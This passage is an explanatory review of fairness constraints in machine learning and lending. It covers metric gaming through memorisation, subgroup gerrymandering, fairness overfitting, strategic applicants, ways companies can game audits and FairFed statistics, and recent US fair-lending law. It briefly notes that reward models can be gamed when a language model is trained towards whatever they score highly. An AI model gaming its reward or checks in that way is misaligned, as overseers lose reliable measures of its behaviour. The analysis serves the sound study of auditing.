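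Surrogates without an upper limit are riskier still. One common choice averages people's distances from the threshold, counting distances below it as negative. If one person in ten in B lies 9 units above the threshold and the rest lie 1 unit below, the average is zero. A group split evenly between 1 unit above and 1 unit below has the same average, but the rule selects 50% of that group and only 10% of B. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) identifies people far from the threshold as the reason such surrogates are hard to trust.

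If a surrogate stays between 0 and 1 and everybody's score lies within γ (gamma) of 0 or 1, each group's average score is within γ of its selection rate. The gap in selection rates can then exceed the surrogate gap by at most 2γ. Khatti and colleagues state a tighter limit of γ, but the example above contradicts it, because the real gap there is 0.5 while the surrogate gap is zero and γ is 0.4. Under either limit, the practical advice is to make γ small.

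Khatti and colleagues did this by making the surrogate steeper, so that it resembles the jump from rejection to selection. They trained models on census and law-school data to keep one group's selection rate above a chosen fraction of the other's, as in the four-fifths rule. With an ordinary S-shaped surrogate, the models satisfied the constraint as the surrogate measured it but missed the real target by a wide margin. When the researchers multiplied the distances from the threshold by 50, the real ratio closely matched the one they had asked for. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* cautions that too steep a curve makes training harder, because it is almost flat except near the threshold and so gives the optimiser little gradient to follow. Khatti and colleagues did not have this problem.

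This route is the easiest to detect, because the developer only has to count actual decisions at the threshold in use and count again whenever the threshold changes.

### Memorising a favoured subset

A rule can raise a group's true positive rate by becoming slightly more accurate for all its qualified members or perfectly accurate for some of them. The group average can be the same in both cases. Pepin, Igel and Selvan (2024), in *When Can Memorization Improve Fairness?*, call the second method gaming the metric. They calculated how much of a population a rule must memorise, meaning predict perfectly, to hide a given gap.

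Suppose the rule has true positive rates of t_A and t_B, with t_B lower, and that q is the share of the whole population who are qualified members of B. For equal opportunity, the share of the population that the rule must memorise is

q × (t_A − t_B)/(1 − t_B)

The invented lender in the first section had 200 applicants, of whom 50 were good borrowers in group 2. It approved 80% of good borrowers in group 1 and 60% in group 2. The formula gives 0.25 × 0.2/0.4, or 12.5% of all applicants, which is 25 people. If the lender recognises 25 of group 2's good borrowers and approves them all, while still approving 60% of the other 25, it approves 40 of the 50, or 80%. The gap disappears, although the approval rate for those other 25 hasn't changed.

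Pepin and colleagues use "equal opportunity" for a stricter condition, equal accuracy for every label, which amounts to equalized odds when there are only two labels. In that case the fraction in the formula has to be worked out for unqualified people too:

d = (accuracy in A − accuracy in B)/(1 − accuracy in B)

If the rule is less accurate for B on both labels, the model needs to memorise a share of the population between B's share times the smaller d and B's share times the larger d. When B is half the population and the two values of d are 1/3 and 1/2, that is between a sixth and a quarter of the population.

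For demographic parity, with selection rates s_A and s_B, their formula says that this share is enough:

B's share × (s_A − s_B)/(1 − s_B)

The formulas also give a minimum for parity, but it is never above zero, so it rules nothing out. All of them assume that the rule's rates for everyone else stay the same, which is doubtful for parity. If the memorised people are qualified, the rest of B is less qualified on average, and the rule will probably select fewer of them. A rule also doesn't need to memorise anyone to reach parity, because it can select people in B whether or not they are qualified.

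Chang and Shokri provide evidence that training does this in practice. They trained neural networks on half of 2,500 artificial records, in which only about 2% of people were unqualified members of the minority group. They measured memorisation by how much better a model did on a record when that record was in its training data. Equalized odds doubled memorisation for this small subgroup. Pepin and colleagues cite the paper as showing that models memorise much more under equal opportunity constraints, but the increase appeared under equalized odds.

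They also tested how often an attacker could correctly tell whether a given record had been in the training data. Guessing would be right half the time. The results for the same subgroup were as follows.

| Constraint | Correct on training records | Correct on new records | Attacker correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 41.6% | 60.7% |
| Equalized odds | 81.2% | 53.8% | 68.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 47.4% | 39.1% | 60.5% |

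Equalized odds helped the subgroup a little on new records, but most of the improvement appeared only on the training records. Equal opportunity did not affect the subgroup, probably because it places no condition on predictions for unqualified people. If the hard-to-predict people had been qualified, equal opportunity might well have had the same effect as equalized odds.

Testing on new data will show whether a model has memorised individual records, but not whether it is excellent for a recognisable kind of person and poor for the rest of the group, since new people of that kind benefit too. Pepin and colleagues give the example of a contractor who sends one subgroup's cases to a specialised model to pass a fairness requirement. To detect this, an auditor has to check how errors are spread within each group.

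### Balancing groups while subgroups diverge

A rule that selects 80% of qualified young women and 40% of qualified older women has a true positive rate of 60% for women, if there are equal numbers of qualified women in each age group. If the rate for men is also 60%, the rule satisfies equal opportunity even though it selects qualified older women half as often as qualified young women. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. Flexible models are especially prone to it because they can change their decisions for one cluster of similar cases without affecting the others.

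Cherepanova and colleagues saw signs of it in two systems. One was a network that reads chest X-rays, which they trained with a penalty on differences in loss between men and women. For one lung condition, the gap between the sexes in AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks patients, fell from 8.8 points to 1.6, but the differences between age groups grew. The test set had only 234 images, so the figures for each age group rest on very few patients.

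The face-recognition result is better supported. After the researchers adjusted training to help the model tell women's faces apart, dark-skinned people made up 6.3% of the images it newly got wrong and 3.8% of those it newly got right. The adjustment for gender had shifted errors towards people with darker skin, although the training objective did not include skin colour.

### Closing the gap on the training data only

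All the constraints so far apply to gaps measured on training data. A large neural network can fit its training labels perfectly, which makes its true positive rate on that data 100% in every group. The equal opportunity gap on that data is therefore zero, and so is the penalty, even if the gap is large for new people.

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* with MinDiff, a fairness method in Google's TensorFlow toolkit. They trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where only 6% of the blond people were men, and used MinDiff to penalise the gap in true positive rates between men and women. The penalty helped small networks but did almost nothing for networks large enough to fit all the training labels, because those networks had no gap on the training data to penalise.

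Demographic parity doesn't have this problem. A model that fits the labels perfectly selects each group at its recorded base rate, so if those rates differ, the gap remains and the model is still penalized for it. But a model that meets parity on its training data can still miss it on new people. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary training with three fairness methods on the COMPAS records. Every method had a larger gap on new data than on the training data, especially when there was little training data. For some of the fairness methods, the difference between the two gaps was twice as large as with ordinary training.

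Laakom and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the difference for demographic parity. It depends on how much the model retains about the people in its training data and on the sizes of the two groups, n₀ and n₁, through the factor

1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)

With 500 people in each group, the factor is about 0.004. With 950 in one group and 50 in the other, it is about 0.020, five times as large, although the total is the same. The limit doesn't depend on labels. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) similarly concludes that a parity measurement carries over only if the model has not adapted too closely to its data and neither group is too small.

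A model can have a small gap between groups in its training data and a much larger one outside it. In Chang and Shokri's artificial data, equalized odds training cut the gap to 0.1 points on the training records but left a gap of 27.5 points on new records. The adjustment that Cherepanova and colleagues made to face recognition reduced the gap between men and women from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new photographs of people in the training data. For people who were not in the training data, the gap rose from 4.2 points to 8.1.

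### A tighter parity budget on income data

A constraint can also work as intended and still substantially change a model's result on another criterion. Rivas and Frank studied this with 45,222 records from Adult, a standard census dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear model, and a small neural network. The constraint used each person's sex, but neither model could use it to make predictions.

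They constrained the gap between the average scores of men and women through a budget τ (tau), which limits the square of that gap. A budget of 0.015, for example, allows a gap of about 12 points. After each pass through the data, λ changes by the amount by which the squared gap exceeds the budget:

new λ = max(0, λ + gap² − τ)

They also used adversarial training, which slightly alters the training records to provoke errors, so that the model learns to resist such changes. The table shows averages over three runs, with the models tested on unaltered records. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on low earners, so guessing would score 50%. The last column in each half is the men's true positive rate minus the women's, in percentage points.

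| Budget τ | Linear: balanced accuracy | Linear: selection gap | Linear: true positive gap | Network: balanced accuracy | Network: selection gap | Network: true positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 18.5 | +17.3 | 77.5% | 18.3 | +8.7 |
| 0.025 | 72.7% | 14.7 | +9.7 | 76.4% | 15.0 | +2.1 |
| 0.020 | 71.3% | 12.1 | +3.6 | 75.5% | 12.8 | −2.8 |
| 0.015 | 69.1% | 9.1 | −3.0 | 74.3% | 10.0 | −8.7 |
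| 0.010 | 67.3% | 6.7 | −7.4 | 73.0% | 7.9 | −13.5 |
| 0.005 | 61.1% | 1.3 | −17.9 | 69.9% | 4.1 | −21.6 |

The surrogate worked here, since the real selection gap was always smaller than the score gap the budget allowed. Accuracy fell faster as the budget tightened, and the linear model lost over 6 points in the last step.

Meanwhile, the gap in true positive rates shrank to zero, then grew in the opposite direction. With no budget, the linear model correctly identified a larger share of the high-earning men than of the high-earning women. At the tightest budget, it identified a larger share of the women, by about the same margin. A developer who watched only the selection gap would have seen steady improvement. The selection gap can shrink while the gap in true positive rates grows because the selection gap has several components, which can offset one another.

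Much of the improvement came from levelling down. At a budget of 0.015, the linear model's selection rate fell by 8.4 points for men and rose by only 1.0 for women, so about 90% of the narrowing came from selecting fewer men. For the network, the figure was nearly 80%. The share of high-earning men the linear model selected fell from 58% to 42%, while the share of high-earning women rose from 40% to 45%.

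Three runs are too few to say where the reversal happens. Near the crossing point, the true positive gap typically varied by 4 or 5 points between runs, which is more than the average gap. Rivas and Frank tested each run at four strengths of attack, and the direction reversed in 18 of the 24 resulting paths. They used one dataset and did not test the parity budget without adversarial training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. But it does show that a fairly ordinary constraint can produce the reversal, which their theorem had only shown was possible.

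### Which criterion is harder to satisfy emptily

A model can satisfy demographic parity perfectly without knowing who is qualified. Equal opportunity penalizes that ignorance, as the lottery showed. If the labels are accurate and nobody can alter them, equal opportunity is harder to satisfy than demographic parity without making reasonable decisions about the disadvantaged group, at least on new data.

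The advantage disappears if the learner or its developer can influence the labels. The lender that used a second model to guess which refused applicants would have repaid measured a true positive rate of 79% in group 2, when the real rate was 60%. That error was accidental, but if training had adjusted the second model along with the decision rule, it could easily have reduced the penalty without changing any decisions, by making the second model predict fewer good borrowers among refused applicants. A developer can get the same result by choosing a convenient definition of "qualified". If only the people the rule selects count as qualified, for example, every group has a true positive rate of 100%. Reward models may be vulnerable to this problem, because their labels are judgements about answers that a model wrote.

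Relabelling people does not change selection rates, so it cannot be used to meet demographic parity. Because demographic parity and equal opportunity have different weaknesses, requiring both would make it harder to meet the constraints through arbitrary selection or relabelling. It would also reduce accuracy further, and it would not address levelling down, loose surrogates, diverging subgroups or overfitting.

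### Defences and their limits

The obvious response to overfitting is to measure the gap on data the optimiser has not used. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, adjusting finished scores reduced the selection gap in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where it exceeded 20 points. Each of the other five also succeeded after one of two changes to the measurement: fitting the thresholds on held-out data or requiring a minimum group size. When the original gap was under 5 points, the adjustment made things worse in 3 of 4 cases, so a small measured gap may be better left alone.

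Once training uses held-out data, those data can no longer show how the model performs on new cases. Cherepanova and colleagues applied fairness penalties to a separate set of X-rays, and the average gap on the test set still rose, from 4.7 points to between 5.4 and 9.1, depending on the penalty. The test set was small, so the size of that increase is uncertain. But the penalties also failed to reduce the gap on the much larger separate set, to which they were applied directly. A developer needs one dataset for training, another for tuning the constraint and a third reserved for the final test.

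Stopping the model from fitting its training data perfectly also helps. Veldanda and colleagues made MinDiff work in large networks by ending training early, penalising large values of w, or "flooding", which pushes the loss back up whenever it falls below a set level. With these additions, the large networks became fairer than the small ones.

An auditor who has selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates for every group, with and without the constraint, can detect both arbitrary selection and levelling down. True and false positive rates depend on labels, so errors in the labels make the audit less reliable. The audit also needs enough people in each group. If a held-out set has 25 qualified members of group B and the rule selects 80% of them, the standard error of that figure is 8 percentage points, which is larger than many of the gaps auditors look for.

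Small numbers are an even bigger obstacle for checks within groups. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 subgroups from just six characteristics, including ethnic background and nationality. One well-known remedy multiplies each subgroup's gap by its share of the population before comparing it with the tolerance. This makes the statistics manageable, but with a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, even if the model is wrong about every member.

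The weighting also discourages developers from collecting more data on small subgroups. Suppose a model is correct for 85% of people overall and 15% of people in one subgroup. If the subgroup is 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007 and the model passes. If the developer gathers more examples until the subgroup is 20% of the data, and nothing else changes, the weighted gap is 0.14 and the same model fails.

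Himmelreich and colleagues suggest testing whether the model is good enough for each subgroup, instead of whether it is equally good for all of them. The auditor sets a floor, such as 70% accuracy, and decides whether to presume the model fair or unfair. For a subgroup with 25 people in the data, a model presumed fair fails only if it is right about 13 or fewer of them, while a model presumed unfair passes only if it is right about 21 or more. A model that is right about 14 to 20 passes under the first presumption and fails under the second.

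## How applicants and audited companies respond to a constraint

Applicants find out what a lender looks for and adjust, and companies that have to pass a fairness audit do the same with what the audit checks. Most of the examples so far leave this out and treat applicants as fixed.

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects can change the information they submit. In the standard model, which Podimata (2025) sets out in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, the decision maker first announces a rule. Each applicant the rule would reject then looks for the change that would get them approved with the least money and effort, and makes it if approval is worth that much to them. The decision maker sees only the altered information.

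Some changes applicants make, such as opening extra credit accounts to raise a credit score, count as manipulation because they don't affect the true outcome. Others, such as studying harder before applying to a university, count as improvement because they make the applicant better qualified. The model usually assumes that applicants know the rule exactly, which Podimata says is seldom true.

### How a constrained rule can end up less fair

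Suppose a lender must use the same cutoff for everyone, and these shares of groups A and B would pass each cutoff.

| Cutoff | Selected in A | Selected in B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 15% | 5% | 10 |
| 70 | 35% | 15% | 20 |
| 60 | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| 50 | 80% | 55% | 25 |
| 40 | 92% | 77% | 15 |
| 30 | 97% | 90% | 7 |

The gap is small when the cutoff is very high or very low, because the lender then rejects or accepts nearly everyone. With no constraint, the lender uses a cutoff of 70. To narrow the gap from 20 points to 10, it raises the cutoff to 80.

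Now suppose that every applicant can add up to 20 points to their score and finds it worthwhile to do so. Anyone with a true score of 50 can reach 70, so a cutoff of 70 selects the people whom a cutoff of 50 would have selected before, and the gap is 25 points. A cutoff of 80 works like a cutoff of 60, and the gap is 30 points. The constrained rule now has a larger gap than the unconstrained one, which Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) call a fairness reversal in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*.

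It happens because the lender narrowed the gap by turning away people with scores in the 70s, who make up 20% of A and 10% of B. They are closest to the new cutoff, so they can most easily qualify again. The result also depends on how much applicants can manipulate their scores. If they could add only 10 points, the gap would be 20 under the constrained rule and 30 under the unconstrained one, so the constraint would still narrow the gap.

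A rule that becomes fairer by lowering its cutoff avoids the problem. If the lender had started at 50 and moved to 40, the gap would have fallen from 25 points to 15. After 10 points of manipulation, the gap would be 15 points without the constraint and 7 with it. Estornell and colleagues proved that, for a single cutoff on a single score, some amount of manipulation produces a reversal if and only if the fair rule is stricter than the unconstrained one. Their proof assumes the gap has one peak, as it does in the table. The proof covers gaps in both selection rates and true positive rates, so choosing equal opportunity over demographic parity does not prevent a reversal.

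The lender is likely to become stricter if its most accurate cutoff is already above the peak. Members of the better-off group are then overrepresented just above the cutoff, and rejecting them narrows the gap with little loss of accuracy. Fewer unqualified people can manipulate their way past the stricter rule, so with enough manipulation it can end up more accurate than the unconstrained rule.

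Estornell and colleagues tested this on COMPAS and on data about law students and community crime. Reversals were common in the law school and crime data when the models used several features, but rare on COMPAS, where the most predictive features were less closely tied to race. A computer calculated the best manipulation for each simulated applicant, so the tests don't show how often real applicants would cause a reversal.

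The reversal also depends on the lender having to ignore group membership. With separate cutoffs of 80 for A and 70 for B, the lender would select 15% of each group. After 20 points of manipulation, it would select 60% of A and 55% of B. The resulting gap would be 5 percentage points, compared with 25 under a single cutoff of 70.

### Hiding the constraint

Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Partial Fairness Awareness* that when a lender keeps its fairness constraint secret so that applicants can't exploit it, qualified applicants aim at the wrong target, waste effort and get rejected anyway. They propose that the lender publish a list of possible constraints without revealing which one applies. In their simulations, applicants start out thinking that each constraint on the list is equally likely, and revise that belief after every acceptance or rejection. On three real datasets and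 one artificial one, publishing the list produced smaller selection gaps than full disclosure, and the lender accepted about as many qualified people or more.

The protection probably wears off, because Lv and colleagues also proved that applicants eventually work out which constraint is in force and then know as much as they would under full disclosure. In one set of tests, the selection gap grew from 17.0 points after 5 rounds of applications to 18.8 after 40, and it was larger when applicants learned faster. Few people apply to the same lender 40 times, but applicants can learn from one another or pay an adviser who has seen many applications.

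### Whether applicants have a reason to improve

A rule also affects whether it is worth becoming better qualified. The economists Coate and Loury modelled this for employers who cannot directly observe whether an applicant has a skill. Komiyama and Shimao (2018), in *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome*, adapt the model to machine learning. Acquiring the skill raises an applicant's chance of getting the job from the false positive rate f to the true positive rate t, so

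value of the skill = value of the job × (t − f)

People acquire a skill if its expected benefit is more than it costs them. If a job is worth 10,000 and the employer hires 80% of skilled applicants and 20% of unskilled ones, the skill raises an applicant's chance of getting the job by 60 percentage points, so it is worth 6,000. If the employer believes that few people in group B have the skill, it may set them such a high bar that it hires only 20% of the skilled and 2% of the unskilled. The skill is then worth only 1,800 to people in B, so fewer of them acquire it, and the employer's belief comes true. This can happen even if the two groups are equally able and the employer's test works equally well for both.

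A hiring quota, which amounts to demographic parity, doesn't necessarily fix this. An employer that still expects few skilled applicants in B may meet the quota by lowering its hiring standard for that group until it hires 95% of the skilled and 85% of the unskilled. The skill is then worth 1,000. If the employer fills B's places by lottery, t equals f and the skill is worth nothing.

Equalized odds makes t and f the same in both groups, so the skill is worth the same in each. Equal opportunity equalizes only t, so the skill's value can still differ between groups. In an earlier example, a rule selected 80% of qualified people in both groups, but 5% of unqualified people in A and 30% in B. Under that rule, the skill would be worth 7,500 in A and 5,000 in B. Komiyama and Shimao compared equalized odds with demographic parity and with a single cutoff for everyone. Only equalized odds removed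 the disparity between groups, but on real data it gave the lowest total welfare for the firm and the applicants combined.

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models applicants who can either manipulate their score or improve. Improvement costs more but raises the score further. People just below the cutoff manipulate, because a small boost is probably enough, while people further down may choose to improve if it doesn't cost too much. A constraint that lowers the cutoff for the disadvantaged group therefore weakens its members' incentive to improve, since more of them can qualify as they are or by manipulating. If the lender also raises the cutoff for the other group, its members have more reason to improve. This happens even when both groups face the same costs.

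They simulated these choices with the credit scores from the 2016 study, for black and white borrowers. A lender that ignored applicants' responses ended up with a smaller share of creditworthy black applicants under either constraint than under none. Under demographic parity, it also set a much lower cutoff for black applicants than a lender that anticipated the responses. The difference between the two lenders was smaller under equal opportunity. The lender that anticipated the responses could meet either constraint and still encourage improvement.

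The size of these effects is doubtful. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite evidence that genuine improvement raises a credit score by 45 to 85 points, but their simulation appears to treat that gain as 45% to 85% of the scale. On a scale from 300 to 850, 45 to 85 points would be about 8% to 15%.

### Whether lenders have a reason to predict better

Hardt and colleagues claimed that equal opportunity creates an incentive to predict better. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) shows that requiring equal selection rates or equal false positive rates can create the same incentive, because better predictions can also raise the profit available to a lender under those constraints.

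The strength of the incentive does differ. The lender with four bands of applicants and two equal-sized groups would earn these profits.

| | With its current score | With perfect prediction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10,300 | 25,650 | 15,350 |
| Equal opportunity | 9,417 | 25,650 | 16,233 |
| Demographic parity | 8,400 | 22,680 | 14,280 |

Perfect prediction is most valuable under equal opportunity, where it removes the cost of the constraint, and least valuable under demographic parity, where the cost remains.

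Either constraint can also make it worth correcting the data on a small group. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) points out that, with no constraint, errors in B's data affect only decisions about B, so a lender with few applicants from B has little to gain by fixing them. Once a constraint makes each group's cutoff depend on the other's, the same errors also distort decisions about A.

### Passing the audit

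A company that must pass an audit may find it cheaper to influence the result than to improve its model. Some ways of influencing the result are easier under one criterion than the other.

| What the company does | Where it is easier |
|---|---|
| Discourages weak applicants from applying | Demographic parity |
| Picks a convenient definition of "qualified" | Equal opportunity |
| Submits a favourable test sample | Equal opportunity |
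| Changes the model after the audit | Equal opportunity |
| Merges groups, or picks the metric it passes | About the same |

The invented lender in the first section approved 70 of 100 applicants in group 1 and 40 of 100 in group 2, which fails the four-fifths rule. Suppose it persuades 30 people in group 2 not to apply, all of whom it would have refused. It now approves 40 of 70, or 57%, and passes without making any more loans. To raise its true positive rate in the same way, it would have to discourage people it was going to refuse but who would have repaid, and it can't easily tell who they are.

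An equal opportunity audit can use only people known to be qualified, so its samples are often small. Suppose a rule selects 80% of qualified people in group A and 70% in group B, and the auditor accepts gaps of up to 5 percentage points. With 100 qualified people from each group, the rule will pass by luck about 22% of the time. A company that privately tries five such samples and submits the best one has about a 70% chance of passing. An auditor checking demographic parity can prevent this by asking for every decision the company made, so that the company cannot pick a favorable sample.

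A lender could pass an equal opportunity audit and then change its cutoffs. If labels take 18 to 24 months to arrive, as in the 2016 credit data, nobody could fully measure its new true positive rates for about that long, but a change in its selection rates would be measurable as soon as it had made enough decisions.

Under either criterion, a company can make its results look fairer by merging groups, because an average can hide a subgroup's low rate. It can also choose a favorable metric, even when everyone agrees on the criterion. Himmelreich and colleagues note that some metrics take the difference between two rates and others take the ratio. Selection rates of 4% and 2% differ by only 2 points but fail the four-fifths rule, because one is half the other. Rates of 90% and 75% differ by 15 points but satisfy the rule. An auditor can prevent both tactics by fixing the groups and the metric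 before seeing any results.

### Steering a reported statistic

Several banks can train a model together without sharing their customers' records. Each bank trains on its own data and sends its model updates to a central server, which combines them. Under a method called FairFed, each bank also reports its equal opportunity gap, and the server gives more weight to banks whose gap is close to the average. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, tested whether a participant could exploit this by training its model to match the average gap instead of closing its own.

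The attack is possible, but it gained little in tests with three participants. On a German credit dataset, the attacker matched the average almost exactly, and its weight rose from 34.2% to 34.9%. But the honest participants had no gap there, so the attacker had to give up most of its own bias to match them. It kept only 21% of the gap it could have reached by maximizing bias. On Taiwanese credit data and American census data, where the honest participants were also unfair, it kept 65% and 59% of that gap but never matched the average.

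The alternative that Trivedi and colleagues propose, also called Fairis, ignores the average. It gives each participant a weight proportional to

η − its own gap

where η (eta) is a number slightly above 1. If η is 1.01 and three participants have gaps of 0, 0 and 0.5, the unfair one gets about 20% of the weight instead of a third. On the Taiwanese data, Fairis cut the weight of a bias-maximizing attacker to 19.8%, even though the attack had cost the attacker less than one point of accuracy and would have escaped a check on accuracy alone. On the census data, an attacker of the same strength got slightly more than a third, because the honest participants reported even larger gaps.

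Fairis relies on participants to report their gaps honestly, so a bank could lie and report zero. Even honest reports can mislead. Suppose one bank has 99 qualified applicants from A and 1 from B and approves them all, while another has 1 from A and 99 from B and approves none. Each bank has a gap of zero, but together they approve 99% of qualified applicants from A and 1% from B. Trivedi and colleagues confirmed with a computer-checked proof that the pooled gap can be 98 points when every local gap is zero. A single company could get the same result by having its branches audited separately. The same arithmetic applies to selection rates.

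### Which responses need an applicant

Fairness reversal and weaker reasons to improve both require people who want a particular decision and can change the information the rule uses. Job candidates are one example. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite research by Goergen and colleagues, who found that candidates present themselves as more analytical when an algorithm assesses them. People who reword messages to get them through content filters are another example. If a developer narrows the gap between two dialects by making a filter stricter for everyone, rewording could widen it again.

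Neither response can occur while a developer grades a model on a fixed test set, because the messages or applications in it stay the same whatever the rule. A filter could therefore pass a fairness test before release and fail the same test once its users have adapted. A fixed test set does not prevent a company from manipulating an audit, since that requires only that the company has something to gain, and a company that knows the test in advance can prepare for it. When a language model is trained against a reward model, no applicants are adapting to a rule, but the answers still change because training pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

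## Knowing which group a person belongs to

Comparing two groups' selection rates or true positive rates requires knowing who belongs to which group. The hypothetical lenders in earlier sections always had this information, but real lenders often don't, and American law stops many of them from asking for it.

A lender that applies a separate cutoff to each group needs to know every applicant's group when it decides. If it instead applies a fairness constraint during training, it needs only the groups of the past applicants in its training data. The finished model can then run without new applicants' groups, as the income models trained by Rivas and Frank did. The lender still needs to know the groups of some new applicants to check that the constraint is working.

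### Enforcing a constraint without seeing the group

A model without access to group membership can still close a gap by using information that differs between the groups. Suppose the lender with four bands of applicants and two equal-sized groups may not use group membership, but knows whether each applicant lives in the north or the south of the city. In every band, 80% of group A lives in the north and 80% of group B lives in the south.

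The lender's cheapest way to reach demographic parity is to refuse everyone in the north's second band and a random half of those in its top band. It then approves 340 people in each group and keeps 66% of its maximum profit, compared with 82% with separate cutoffs. Under equal opportunity, it keeps 78%, compared with 91% with separate cutoffs.

Under parity, 60 people in B also lose loans they would have had with no constraint, because they live in the north among people from A. With separate cutoffs, nobody in B would have lost a loan. Within A, the lender refuses 200 northerners with a 95% chance of repaying while lending to 40 southerners with an 85% chance. Neither criterion detects this unfairness within groups.

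This approach works better the more closely addresses track group membership. If everyone in A lived in the north and everyone in B in the south, the lender could reproduce separate cutoffs exactly. If addresses were unrelated to group membership, its best way to reach parity would be to refuse the entire top band, where A has more people, and lend only to the second band, where the groups have equal numbers, keeping 12% of its profit. A model that enforces parity without data on group membership therefore depends on stand-ins for it, which makes the model's legal position uncertain.

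### What American lenders may collect and use

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and now covers race, religion, national origin, sex and age, among other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, called Regulation B. These rules generally forbid lenders from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, as *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) explains.

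Mortgages are the main exception, because another law requires many mortgage lenders to collect and report applicants' race and gender. Other lenders are allowed to ask to test their own compliance, as long as applicants know they don't have to answer. Few do, perhaps because they fear the data would support claims against them.

This helps explain why research depends on so few datasets. The credit scores in the 2016 study came from a Federal Reserve project ordered by Congress. The project matched credit records with personal data held by the Social Security Administration, which an ordinary lender could not have done.

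Separate cutoffs by race or sex would very probably be illegal even if a lender had the data. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), age is the only protected characteristic a credit-scoring system may use as a variable. The CFPB says that a lender that directly considers a protected characteristic when evaluating an application would typically be liable for disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of that characteristic. Lenders that want to help the disadvantaged group have no general exemption, whichever fairness criterion they use to set the cutoffs.

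Constraints applied during training are harder to classify. Regulation B bars lenders from using self-test data to evaluate creditworthiness, so training a lending model on that data is risky. It also prohibits using neutral criteria as stand-ins for protected characteristics if the lender chose them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. A court could apply this rule to a model trained to rely on addresses to achieve parity. Building several ordinary models and picking the one with the smallest gap is probably less legally risky, but the lender still needs group data to measure the gaps.

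### American law in late 2026

Until 2026, lenders also had to consider disparate impact, a legal theory under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. A lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, but might still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would have met that need.

This never amounted to a requirement of demographic parity. Kumar and colleagues report that higher courts generally expected a comparison of approval rates among *qualified* applicants, which is closer to equal opportunity. But courts use information about creditworthiness to judge who is qualified, while equal opportunity depends on who would repay.

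Regulation B had recognized disparate impact since 1977. The CFPB removed it in a rule that was published on April 22, 2026, and took effect on July 21. The CFPB argued that the text of the Act refers only to discrimination, not to the effects of a lender's practices, and that the threat of liability encourages lenders to take race into account. Critics such as the National Consumer Law Center, in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, answer that regulators and courts had read the Act as covering effects too for 50 years.

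Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The rule doesn't ban these checks, but lenders now have less reason to make them and no assurance that the checks are legally safe.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act against lenders other than banks, took the same position in August. Under its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the agency will no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context, but it will still bring disparate-treatment claims under the Act. The statement lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies" for measuring disparities. The FTC agreed to relax some obligations that earlier settlements had imposed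 on two companies and one individual.

The legal option closest to a group-specific threshold is also more limited now. Special purpose credit programs let lenders offer credit to people who would not otherwise get it, and lenders could require participants to share a characteristic such as race or sex. The new rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. The existing rules still apply to programs run by nonprofits or authorized by law.

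Regulators have also withdrawn their guidance on these programs. In June, the CFPB moved to withdraw a 2020 advisory that had shown lenders how to set them up, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. Seven federal agencies then rescinded a 2022 joint statement on the programs, effective August 25 (FDIC, NCUA, OCC, CFPB, HUD, DOJ, and FHFA, 2026). The Federal Reserve withdrew the same statement separately (Cooley, *Federal Agencies Rescind Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs*).

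Two lawsuits seek to overturn the CFPB's rule, and both appear to be pending. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued in Massachusetts on October 29. The National Consumer Law Center represents the plaintiffs in the Massachusetts case, which it announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

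Disparate impact still applies to much American lending. The Supreme Court recognized it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so it still covers mortgages. Several states, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, also recognize it, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. Illinois will apply it to loans and credit cards from January 1, 2027, according to Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026).

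*As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported in September that California's legislature had responded with a bill to strengthen the state's own enforcement. The bill appears to be AB 801, which would require regular examinations of covered mortgage lenders, according to the Greenlining Institute.

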